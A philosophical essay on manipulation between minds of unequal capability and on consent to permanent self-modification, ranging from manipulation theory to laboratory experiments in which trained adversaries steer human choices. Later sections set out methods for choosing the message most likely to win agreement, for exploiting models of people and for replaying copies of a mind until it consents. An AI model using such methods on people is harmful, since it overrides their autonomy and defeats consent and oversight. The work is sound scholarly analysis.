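# Manipulation Between Minds of Very Unequal Capability, and Consent to Irreversible Self-Modification

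## The problem of asking permission from someone you can predict

Consent is permission that makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, such as operating on them or borrowing their car. People rely on it most when one party knows far more than the other, as a surgeon knows more than a patient. But it is also least secure then, because the party who knows more can often predict the answer. A large difference between two agents in intelligence, speed, knowledge or resources (a capability gap) lets the stronger one predict the reply to each way of asking and choose a way that gets a yes. The problem is worse when the request is for a lasting change to the weaker party's mind, because the change may also turn them into someone who wouldn't complain about it.

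Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, a short post on a forum for AI safety research, describes a babysitter who wants to respect a child's preferences. From experience, she knows what he will notice, feel, say he wants and do in a given environment, which includes her own manner. Suppose he will ask to paint if she leaves the paints on the table, and ask for a story if she remarks that it is getting dark. If she clears the table, mentions the dark and then asks "What would you like to do?", she has already settled his answer. She cannot avoid this by declining to choose, because the paints have to be either on the table or off it.

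Kumar's general question is how to respect the wishes of someone you have a great deal of control over. The stronger party can alter, perhaps without meaning to, any sign it might use to check whether it is respecting those wishes. The babysitter, for example, can bring about requests, smiles, the absence of complaint and thanks the next morning. A stricter test does not obviously help. One reader who replied to *Consent across power differentials* pointed to powerful people who sincerely want no flatterers around them. Their flatterers respond by also trying not to seem like flatterers.

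Most familiar cases of this kind involve someone with an agenda. Kumar lists rape, advertising, representative democracy and colonisation, and suspects that such cases have taught people to think of consent mainly as a defence against self-interest and corruption. But the core of the problem remains even without a bad motive. A loving babysitter can predict a child's answer as well as a scheming one can. Her good will changes which answer she steers him towards, which matters a lot for his welfare, but his answer still depends on her steering.

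A close parallel comes from republican political philosophy, which defines freedom as not living under anyone's uncontrolled power. One of its standard examples, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. They are better off than the slaves of a cruel master but still unfree, because he could start whipping them whenever he liked. Critics bring up parents, whose power over their children nobody wants to abolish. Republicans answer that family life can be valuable as a whole even if the arbitrary power in it is not, and that children's rights were a gain precisely because they reduced that power.

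The republican remedy is to put the power under the control of the person subject to it, but here the parallel with the babysitter becomes weaker. Philip Pettit, the theory's main contemporary proponent, imagines Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. Bob's power over Andrea is not arbitrary, because he has to follow her instructions. But if Bob could predict what would lead Andrea to give one instruction or another, and could arrange it, having to follow her instructions would constrain him very little.

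Some of Kumar's readers doubted that the babysitter needs consent at all. One argued that a much cleverer party who truly cares for a weaker one will often, and rightly, steer it without consent, as a babysitter distracts a baby who is heading for danger. On this view, consent presupposes that each person is the best available judge of their own good, which is almost always true between adult humans but might be false between a human and a superintelligence. This seems right for a baby in danger. It is a much weaker justification for steering others in general, because the stronger party decides when the weaker is no longer the best judge. It also replaces the question of what the child wants with what he would want if he were as clever as the babysitter, and he cannot check her answer to that.

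Kumar also thinks that a single round of asking and agreeing is too simple a picture of consent. Respecting people largely means leaving them room to object, change their minds, and realise things they could not have anticipated at the start. Kumar tentatively suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the differences in power as far as possible and decide things jointly, though Kumar does not believe anyone can remove those differences completely.

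### Which advantages matter

Kumar names several forms that such power can take: brute force and the resources that supply it, the support of others, intelligence, speed, and knowledge or experience. Not all of them bear on manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, and physical force belongs with coercion. A robber with a gun doesn't need a subtle understanding of the victim. Money can also be used as a threat, but it helps with manipulation when it buys information about people and control over their surroundings. Allies can likewise frighten someone by their numbers, or they can be the friends whose disapproval makes one option feel shameful.

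Intelligence, speed and knowledge directly affect the stronger party's ability to manipulate, because each improves its psychological model, which is whatever it uses to predict how the other will react to words, options or events. Intelligence allows more detailed predictions over longer periods. Speed, which Kumar regards as nearly the same as intelligence, allows a party to work through many possible replies while the other is still finishing a sentence. Knowledge is the most ordinary of these advantages and may be enough alone, as with the babysitter, who can learn to predict the child in a few evenings without unusual intelligence.

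A reply to the post added a form that Kumar had left out, and Kumar accepted it. In this form, power in one part of life carries over into another, as when a boss has a relationship with an employee whose career depends on the boss. This looks more like pressure than prediction, but it shows that a power gap alone does not settle whether someone consented. Rees and Ichikawa, in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, agree that predatory relations between professors and students or employers and employees are wrong, but they resist the idea that such relations are always nonconsensual.

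The party that better understands the other does not always have more power. Another standard republican example is the slave who studies his master's moods until he can stay in favour and escape most of the interference. His excellent understanding of his master makes him safer but no freer. Flatterers also understand the powerful person they target well, but have less power than that person. The hard case for consent is when the party with the better understanding also controls the setting, the timing and the options.

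### An adviser and a permanent change of temperament

Suppose that Edith, a forty-year-old schoolteacher, is quick to anger and quick to grieve. An adviser far more capable than she is, which might be a person, an organisation or a machine, offers her a treatment that would make her placid for the rest of her life. The adviser has talked with Edith for years. It knows she will say yes if it starts by describing people who were glad they had the treatment, and does so the evening after she has shouted at her son. It also knows she will say no if it raises the subject the morning after her choir has sung a requiem, when she has wept and felt better for it. In either conversation, it would tell her only true things and make no threats.

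The adviser is offering Edith a self-modification, a deliberate change to one's own body, abilities, memories, motives or values. Learning to type is a mild example. Edith's treatment is a more troubling kind because it would change what she cares about as well as what she can do. In a stock example from *preference stability*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He expects that he would commit murder if he took it, and he judges that prospect by his current values. His refusal depends on knowing what the pill does. Edith has heard an accurate description of her treatment, but she has never been placid and may not be able to imagine what that would be like.

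Edith's consent would make a large moral difference. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, starts from a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. If you agree, you release the traveller from a duty not to take it. Taking it might still be wrong on balance, say because the trip is trivial and your family needs the car, but it no longer wrongs you in the way that taking it unasked would have. Renzo thinks people have this power because it serves their autonomy. Without it, nobody could have surgery or get a neighbour to water the plants without being wronged. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likens the power to magic because a nod is enough to create or remove other people's rights. Consent, Hurd writes, turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake" (quoted in Simons, *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*).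 Edith's consent would likewise make the adviser's treatment an appointment rather than a very serious assault.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent in medicine requires that the patient have the relevant information, agree voluntarily, and have decision-making capacity, the ability to make the decision in question for herself. Hurd observes that the mental state of consenting may lack moral force when it results from youth, insanity or duress. Edith is forty and sane, and nobody is forcing her, so she seems to meet most of the usual conditions.

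The doubt about Edith's case concerns autonomy, which many writers treat as the value behind consent. Autonomous people live by reasons and motives that are their own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) identifies two components of autonomy, the capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's choices from manipulation by others. Young children lack autonomy, which is why most people accept a babysitter steering them a good deal. Edith has the capacity to rule herself, but the adviser puts her independence in question, and she could lose it without feeling any different.

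Kumar's difficulty also arises if we try to defend Edith's independence by asking whether, on reflection, she endorses her wish to be calm, because the adviser can foresee her reflections too. Influential theories of autonomy use this kind of test. Their critics reply that manipulation can taint the reflective judgment as easily as the original wish, so that judgment needs a test of its own, and so does each further judgment.

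Prediction alone does not spoil consent. A husband of thirty years can predict most of his wife's answers, and she still gives them freely. If Edith would accept the treatment however and whenever the adviser raised it, the adviser's ability to predict her answer would do her little harm. Prediction becomes a worry only if her answer depends on how she is asked and the adviser chooses how to ask. Only experiments can show how much people's answers vary in this way, and we should not assume that an adviser could get any answer it wanted.

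### Two ways of being irreversible

A change can be irreversible because nobody is able to undo it, as when a surgeon has destroyed the tissue or no record survives of how things were before. It can also be irreversible because it removes the wish to undo it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about a future shared with artificial minds, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe how someone could fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change to their motives and then have no will to reverse it, because the new motives are self-protecting.

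A person can be able to reverse a change but no longer want to. Suppose Edith's treatment comes with a free, reliable antidote, which she keeps in the bathroom cabinet. She never takes it, because being upset about losing things like her anger and grief is roughly what the treatment took away. Someone who regrets a permanent operation wants to go back but can't, though that person can at least complain and warn others. An observer can learn almost nothing from Edith's contentment about whether she chose well, because she would be content either way.

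Both sorts of irreversibility undermine the freedom to change one's mind, which ordinary consent relies on. A patient may refuse an intervention even after agreeing to it several times, and a research participant may withdraw at any point. Kumar thought that much of respect consists in leaving people this freedom. Withdrawing consent after the change achieves nothing if nobody can undo it, and someone who has lost the wish to undo it would not withdraw consent.

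Consent is the usual justification for changing a person, but a sufficiently capable adviser can obtain it with the same knowledge of the person's mind that it would use to design the change. In writing on free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states. Ordinary manipulation uses charm, guilt, flattery and careful timing, and few philosophers have explored how the two are related. Edith's case connects them, since one well-timed conversation could lead her to authorise a rewriting of her motives. The adviser could later point to her agreement beforehand and her gratitude since, but it would have foreseen both. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult's if someone shaped the mind, or its circumstances, to produce that consent. Their warning concerns AI systems as the victims,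 but they also expect that powerful AIs might easily persuade humans.

### Who has worked on the problem

Bioethics has the longest practical experience with this problem. Over the twentieth century it replaced trust in the doctor's judgment with a rule that lets even a patient with no medical knowledge veto what any number of physicians recommend. One argument for the rule is that without it, the knowledge gap would leave patients under the arbitrary control of the people treating them. Bioethicists have also dealt with experiences that change a person's core preferences and that nobody can fully understand beforehand, which is close to Edith's situation. Lawyers ask when the weaker party's agreement should stand in dealings between unequal parties. Writers on future minds write about much larger gaps in capability. Bostrom and Shulman consider digital minds whose goals others could reprogram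 directly, and attackers who could practise on exact copies of a mind until they found what worked.

The philosophy of manipulation is the youngest of these fields. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied ordinary manipulation for its own sake. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a work of bioethics by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, includes one of the earliest sustained discussions. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. Philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who knows this and chooses to give the survival figure has manipulated the patient, even though the figure is true.

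## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Philosophers who argue about the surgeon agree on the facts but disagree about what manipulation is. Edith's adviser is a good test of their accounts because it neither lies nor threatens. Suppose it brings up the treatment on the evening after she has shouted at her son, using the words it knows will get her to agree. On some accounts, this is enough to determine whether it manipulated her, while on others we also need to know what it thinks of her state of mind that evening.

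### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In gaslighting, for example, someone makes you doubt your own judgment so that you will rely on theirs. They have to hide what they are doing, because you would stop doubting yourself if you saw it. The definition also fits Edith's case. She hears everything the adviser says but doesn't know why it is saying it tonight, and she has little chance of finding out.

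Nagging is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone day after day hides neither the method nor the aim, and peer pressure and guilt trips are often just as open. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) reports Susser and colleagues' reply that such open influence is really either coercion or persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition but gives an odd result in Edith's case. If the adviser told her that it was raising the subject tonight because she was more likely to agree, it would no longer count as manipulating her, even if she still felt bad enough about her son to say yes.

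### Interference with reasons

A more popular idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reasoning. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that it need not do either. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and good reasons are often effective. In one of Gorin's cases, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who thinks life would not be worth living if there were no God. James gives Jacques the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated Jacques without giving him any bad arguments.

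Gorin has proposed a replacement, which Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes and criticises. Deliberate, non-coercive influence is manipulation if the influencer does any one of the following:

- believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing
- believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by that reason
- is motivated by the target's reason, but leads the target to act on a different one
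- uses a means of influence, such as framing, that does not reliably track reasons

Edith's adviser meets the last condition whatever it thinks of the treatment, because whether she says yes that evening depends on her mood as well as the treatment's merits. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor's ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he thinks would be futile. The doctor truthfully gives her the death rate, knowing that she would keep demanding the treatment if he gave the survival rate. She turns it down, and her opinion of him doesn't change. Gorin considers this manipulation.

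On Massimo Renzo's related account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Edith may be right to take the treatment, but the adviser is still manipulating her if it intends her to accept because of how she feels that evening.

A lot of ordinary influence doesn't track reasons either, which is a difficulty for all such accounts. Cohen's example is a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague who is having a hard time. Cohen also argues that nobody can apply Gorin's definition without already having a feel for what manipulation is. Suppose David tells Dina, truthfully, that a party would be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. This hardly seems manipulative if Dina had asked for his advice, but it does if David sought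 her out, knowing that she was interested in him. The definition doesn't mention who started the conversation. If Cohen is right that this matters, the fact that Edith never asked about the treatment counts against the adviser.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. The classic example is Iago, who uses insinuations and red herrings to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Anne Barnhill accepts most of this but adds that the target must fall short of these ideals in a way that goes against the target's self-interest,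 either typically or in the circumstances.

One of Noggle's cases resembles Edith's. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she might lose her job, to make her anxious and so easier to bully. Jill's job is irrelevant to the holidays, but Edith's outburst is highly relevant to a treatment for anger, so the question in her case is whether the adviser is getting her to give one evening too much weight. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether this is manipulation depends on the influencer's own view of what is ideal. The adviser is manipulating Edith if it thinks she will be overreacting and takes advantage of that, but not if it sincerely thinks she sees her temper most clearly just after losing it.

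Noggle chose this standard partly because whether someone is lying also depends on what they believe. Werner objects with the case of Egon, who is convinced that the ideal condition for other people is whatever serves him. Egon can flatter, frighten and deceive people without manipulating them in Noggle's sense. This problem is especially serious across a large capability gap, because Edith cannot check whether the adviser's idea of her ideal condition has much to do with her good. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which deals with Egon but still requires someone to decide how much weight a bad evening deserves.

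Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. He is manipulating her, but he need not be trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs the drug but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

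Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation, which seems right, since listing someone's options in a favourable order can manipulate them without putting any pressure on them. The amount of pressure also doesn't reliably separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up for your shoes with a rich man who toys with you by offering a million dollars for them. The offer may be harder to resist, but only the threat is coercive. Edith's adviser puts no obvious pressure on her, so it isn't manipulating her in this way unless she agrees partly to avoid disappointing it.

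In one of the earliest papers on the subject, Joel Rudinow (1978) combined the two ideas and defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Edith's remorse would probably count as a weakness. But this definition doesn't explain what the two tactics have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. On this account, the adviser manipulates Edith if it gets her to make a mistake in deciding, such as taking one bad evening as typical of her life, even if the treatment would suit her.

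Cohen replies that you can be manipulated without making a mistake. In Cohen's example, your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While the two of you are discussing it, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. They cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them.

### Carelessness, and operating a person like a machine

Klenk argues that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Persuaders want the other person to change their mind because they see those reasons. For Klenk, influence is manipulation unless the method reveals reasons and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. This covers a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment purely to win votes, without caring about the environment herself. It also covers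 people who sulk to get their way without any conscious plan. It may also cover an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest, although the algorithm doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

Edith's adviser fails Klenk's test. It chose its words because they would get a yes, and it would have chosen them even if they had taught her nothing. A more scrupulous adviser could first rule out every approach that wouldn't help Edith understand her reasons, then pick whichever of the rest will get a yes. This adviser seems to meet both conditions, but it still has a great deal of control over her answer if some informative descriptions of the treatment lead to a yes and others to a no.

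Klenk's test is also very broad. Under it, smiling at a clerk to get better service counts as manipulation, because the smile isn't meant to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that lovers, friends and parents manipulate each other, and thinks that whether this is wrong depends on context.

Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. In one of Cohen's cases, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father, who is in front of his children and already has his hand in his pocket. The father gives him money. He wouldn't have stopped in the street a minute earlier, but giving fits his values, and nothing has gone wrong in his thinking. Cohen still considers this manipulation. In *Manipulation* (2025), Cohen lists ten features that make influence more manipulative, none of which is necessary. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025),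 Cohen argues that what unites the cases is that we see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine.

Edith's adviser acts like the beggar, but with much more skill. It has three of the features on Cohen's list: it gets into her head, exploits a moment when she is vulnerable, and doesn't reveal why it chose that moment. Other features depend on details the example leaves open, such as how the treatment affects her and whether the adviser is acting for its own sake. By Cohen's criteria, this is a fairly clear but imperfect case of manipulation. Relying on perception works only if someone can see what is going on, and Edith can't.

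So the adviser is manipulating Edith on nearly all of these accounts, at least if it thinks she will be overreacting. But the remedy depends on the account. The adviser could satisfy Susser and colleagues by telling her why it chose that evening, and perhaps Noggle by waiting until she had calmed down. Neither change would satisfy Klenk if the adviser still chose its words only for their effect.

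### Why manipulation is wrong

The most obvious objection to manipulation is that it often harms people, but this can't be the only one, because most people think manipulating someone for their own good can also be wrong. Edith could reasonably resent the adviser's choice of evening even if the treatment would make her happier.

Many writers say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) groups it with lies and paternalistic coercion, which deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. Sarah Buss is sceptical, pointing out that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. Buss also thinks an autonomous person would not want to rule out all manipulation, since romance often involves a fair amount of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure reduce autonomy in a sense, because they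 make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. That doesn't help Edith much, because the adviser has given her no false beliefs and put her under no obvious pressure. Her complaint is that the adviser picked the day she was asked, and that she would have given a different answer on another day.

Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers" and not as justifications. Renzo connects this with Kant's principle that we should not use people merely as means. In Renzo's view, manipulators leave their targets' ability to reason intact and use it for their own ends. Even well-meaning manipulators do this, because they still impose an end on the target. Of the usual explanations, this one seems to fit Edith's case best. The adviser needs her to think the decision over and has planned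 on it, and this is true whether or not she ends up worse off.

In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen argues that manipulation doesn't have to be disrespectful. In Cohen's view, people can operate each other like machines without treating each other as objects, for instance in play, and manipulation is often part of being polite or protecting someone's privacy.

Some writers emphasise that manipulation exploits vulnerability. People with little power, money or education are easier to trick or pressure, and some tactics, such as gaslighting, make their victims easier to manipulate again. Prisoners, children and others with little power also sometimes manipulate because they have no other way to get what they want, but an adviser far more capable than Edith can't use that excuse.

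People can also be too quick to see manipulation. Sarah Skwire accused two economists of calling sales practices manipulative because poorer people made choices that the economists thought irrational. Similarly, Edith's choice to give up grief is weak evidence by itself that someone manipulated her, though a friend who would never make that choice might assume so.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation involves no special wrong and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On this view, the adviser presumably wronged Edith by altering her mind without valid consent, and the conversation matters because it made her consent invalid. This explains Edith's case well, but it is harder to find an independent right behind every wrongful guilt trip.

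### Whether it is always wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. If an interrogator can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, it is hard to believe that he should let it explode. The more serious question is whether there is always something wrong with manipulation, even when it is justified. Those who call manipulation pro tanto wrong think it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should use an honest method if he has one that works as well. Those who call manipulation prima facie wrong think there is only a presumption against it, which sometimes doesn't apply at all, as with a feint in football. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes doesn't apply, and that when it does, other considerations can still outweigh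 the wrong.

Gorin gives an example in which the presumption might fail. A doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment but is difficult for her while she is depressed. Gorin thinks this isn't wrong even pro tanto, because the patient isn't responding well to reasons and her own point of view supports the decision. An adviser might say the same about Edith and her temper, but she can think well about the treatment on other days, and on some of them she would refuse it.

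Patricia Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only if the target would endorse the method as well as the result, though it might be enough for them to laugh it off afterwards. Their later reaction is a sensible test for a practical joke but a poor one for Edith's treatment, because afterwards she would be too placid to mind. We would have to ask what she would say before the treatment if she knew how the adviser had planned the conversation.

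In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen goes further than Baron and denies even a presumption against manipulation. Cohen's everyday examples include setting your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed, telling your small daughter that she will prove she is grown up by dressing faster than you, and giving your grumpy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation. It also works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past awkwardness when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. Since a good human life depends on so much manipulation, Cohen concludes that it is not inherently bad.

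This depends partly on how widely we use the word. Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, replies that calling something manipulative is usually a criticism, and that with a broader definition we would still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. Cohen seems right that a lot of everyday influence is harmless even though it relies on psychological tricks. But the stakes in these examples are small, and most adults recognise such tricks and can use them too. Edith's decision is permanent, and she can't recognise what the adviser is doing or do the same in return.

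### Framing that nobody can avoid

The best-known defence of deliberate steering comes from the debate over nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive influences introduced to get people to make better choices. In their standard example, a cafeteria manager puts healthy food at eye level so that more customers will take it. Noggle thinks this is manipulative because it draws attention to something irrelevant, the food's position. Cohen replies that on a short lunch break it is reasonable to take the salad in front of you.

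Defenders of nudging point out that the manager has to put something at eye level. Similarly, a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. They argue that if people can't avoid steering others in some direction, choosing the direction deliberately can't be manipulative. Kumar's babysitter could make the same argument about the paints.

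We can't avoid influencing people unintentionally, but that doesn't entitle us to do it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview, and the car is so full that he can't help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him out just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did.

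This is a good reply to the argument from unavoidability, but it doesn't show that nudges are wrong. Jones is trying to harm his rival, while the cafeteria manager is trying to help the customers. If the manager's choice is acceptable, it is because it helps the customers or because they would approve of it, not because the shelves had to be arranged somehow.

The adviser's position is harder than Jones's in one respect. Most of Jones's bumps are accidents because he can't foresee whom he will knock into. The adviser knows roughly what each way of raising the treatment will do, so its influence on Edith can't be accidental in the same way. Still, it can foresee an effect without choosing anything for the sake of that effect. If it raises the subject at all, it has to pick a day, but it doesn't have to pick one based on when she will say yes. It could ask her well in advance when she would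 like to talk about it.

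## How predicting a mind gives power over its choices

Edith's adviser can predict her answer and chooses things her answer depends on, such as its words, the day it asks and the options it offers. It can therefore work out what she would say in each case and choose one in which she says yes.

### Searching for the message that works

Suppose the adviser has a list of messages it could send, where each message m includes the timing and tone as well as the words. Its psychological model of Edith gives each message a probability of getting a yes, written P(yes | m, model). The adviser sends the message with the highest probability:

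m* = the m that maximises P(yes | m, model)

This formula does not include whether the message is true or whether the treatment would be good for Edith. A sender with scruples would apply the same formula to a shorter list of messages.

Suppose the adviser offers the treatment to a large group of people. Half are mainly tired of their own moods, and half are mainly worried about their children. The adviser can describe the treatment either as a rest or as a way of protecting the family. Tired people say yes 70% of the time to the first description and 20% of the time to the second. For worried people, the rates are reversed. An adviser that can't tell the two kinds apart gets a yes from 45% of the group whichever description it uses, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. An adviser that can tell them apart gives each person the description that suits them and gets a yes from 70%. The increase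 comes entirely from predicting how each person will respond, because the treatment and the arguments are the same in both cases.

Partial knowledge helps too. If the adviser guesses each person's kind correctly with probability q, it gets a yes with probability 0.2 + 0.5q, so being right about four people in five brings it to 60%. Knowing only about the group as a whole can also help. If four-fifths of the group were tired of their moods, an adviser that always described the treatment as a rest would also get 60%. With these two descriptions, even perfect predictions can't get it past 70%. To do better, it needs to find a third description that works better, so its search for descriptions matters as well as its model of each person.

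### Steering people in the laboratory

The founding experiment on this kind of steering is by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks, using records of people who had done the tasks normally. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation, because learning by trial and error on real people would be far too slow. The adversary was rewarded whenever the imitation made the choice the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers. In two of the three tasks, the imitation network followed each volunteer's choices as they were made and gave the adversary information about that person's state.

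In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It was trying to get people to choose one target square, but over 100 rounds it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each. The imitation had learned from 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others. They chose the target square 70% of the time, although the equal rewards gave them no reason to favor it.

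Simulations showed that the adversary worked mainly by hiding rewards. It put rewards on its preferred square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to look there. Some people tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left. People drew a natural conclusion from results that were true but that the adversary had arranged.

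In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbols appeared in a sequence of 350, and it had no information about how each person was responding. After training on data from 770 people, it was tested on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the rare symbols at random times. The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more errors, while keeping them spread out enough that nobody could do well by concentrating only briefly. The effect was modest, but the adversary produced it using only general patterns in how people respond.

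In the third task, a game of trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their imitation on 232 people who had faced random repayments, and then had adversaries play the partner. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 people. It repaid generously at first to gain their trust, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. The same method also worked for a benevolent purpose. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' totals equal, played 155 people and left a smaller gap than either the first adversary or the random partner.

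These adversaries depended heavily on having the right model of their target. In the first task, the adversary trained for humans got its preferred choice only 55% of the time against a standard learning algorithm. An adversary trained on that algorithm succeeded 73% of the time against it, but only 58% against the model of people. Even the right model was imperfect, since the adversary trained for humans succeeded 76% of the time against the model of people but 70% against real people.

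The researchers suggest that the people in the two samples may have differed. More generally, they say, an adversary can push the imitation into situations its training data didn't cover, where it predicts poorly. A wide search will therefore find some messages that work only on the model, along with some that work on the person. Similarly, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that picture changes that researchers found by attacking a machine's vision also affect what people see, but far less than they affect the machine.

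The 70% figure is a poor guide to a decision like Edith's. The volunteers earned forty cents for taking part plus a cent for each smiley face, so they had little reason to think hard. Trials of persuasion in conversation are a better guide to serious decisions. But the method has spread to other settings. In *Learning to Lie*, three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team. The assistant learned a model of how the others' trust in it changed, and used the model to make the team do worse. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the tasks with the squares and the trust game to test language models instead of human volunteers.

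### What the steering changes, and how to detect it

The imitation network in these experiments could predict people but couldn't explain much about them. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, George, Iyer and colleagues replaced it with a network of four units, small enough to inspect. They looked at its fixed points, the levels at which its preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

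In the task with the squares, the adversary changed how people responded to winning nothing. The fixed point for choosing one of the squares and winning nothing moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, which is roughly the difference between making a particular choice 44% of the time and 75% of the time. George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to winning. This pattern fits one of the adversary's tactics in the original experiment, which was to reward its preferred square heavily at first and then only occasionally. People who have learned that a square eventually brings a reward may not be put off by a few unrewarded choices.

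A person's fixed points before the steering began predicted their susceptibility fairly well (correlation −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they were the ones who had started out close to indifferent. This is surprising, because people with no strong leaning might seem the easiest to push.

George and colleagues propose using this to audit systems that hand out rewards. An auditor would fit the small network to the record of each user's choices and raise an alarm if the fixed point for unrewarded choices drifted outside its normal range. They think this could reveal steering before it visibly affects what people do. The method seems promising for an app that rewards its users many times a day, but it requires a long record of choices and a comparison group that nobody has steered. It would be of little use for detecting manipulation in a single, well-timed conversation. A manipulator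 could also use the same measurements to choose which users to target.

### Replaying a mind until it agrees

A network trained on a few hundred strangers is only a rough model of a person, but if someone's mind ran on a computer, a copy of it would be an exact model. *Secure homes for digital people* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of such a mind and tries a billion different inputs on it, restarting from the snapshot after each failure, until it responds the way the attacker wants. Edith would become suspicious if the adviser raised the treatment forty times in one evening, but a restarted mind wouldn't remember the earlier requests.

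If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the mind is so cautious that it would agree, on average, only once in a million attempts. The attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in one million attempts, and about a 95% chance in three million. At ten minutes each, three million conversations would take 57 years one after another, but a thousand copies running in parallel would finish in about three weeks.

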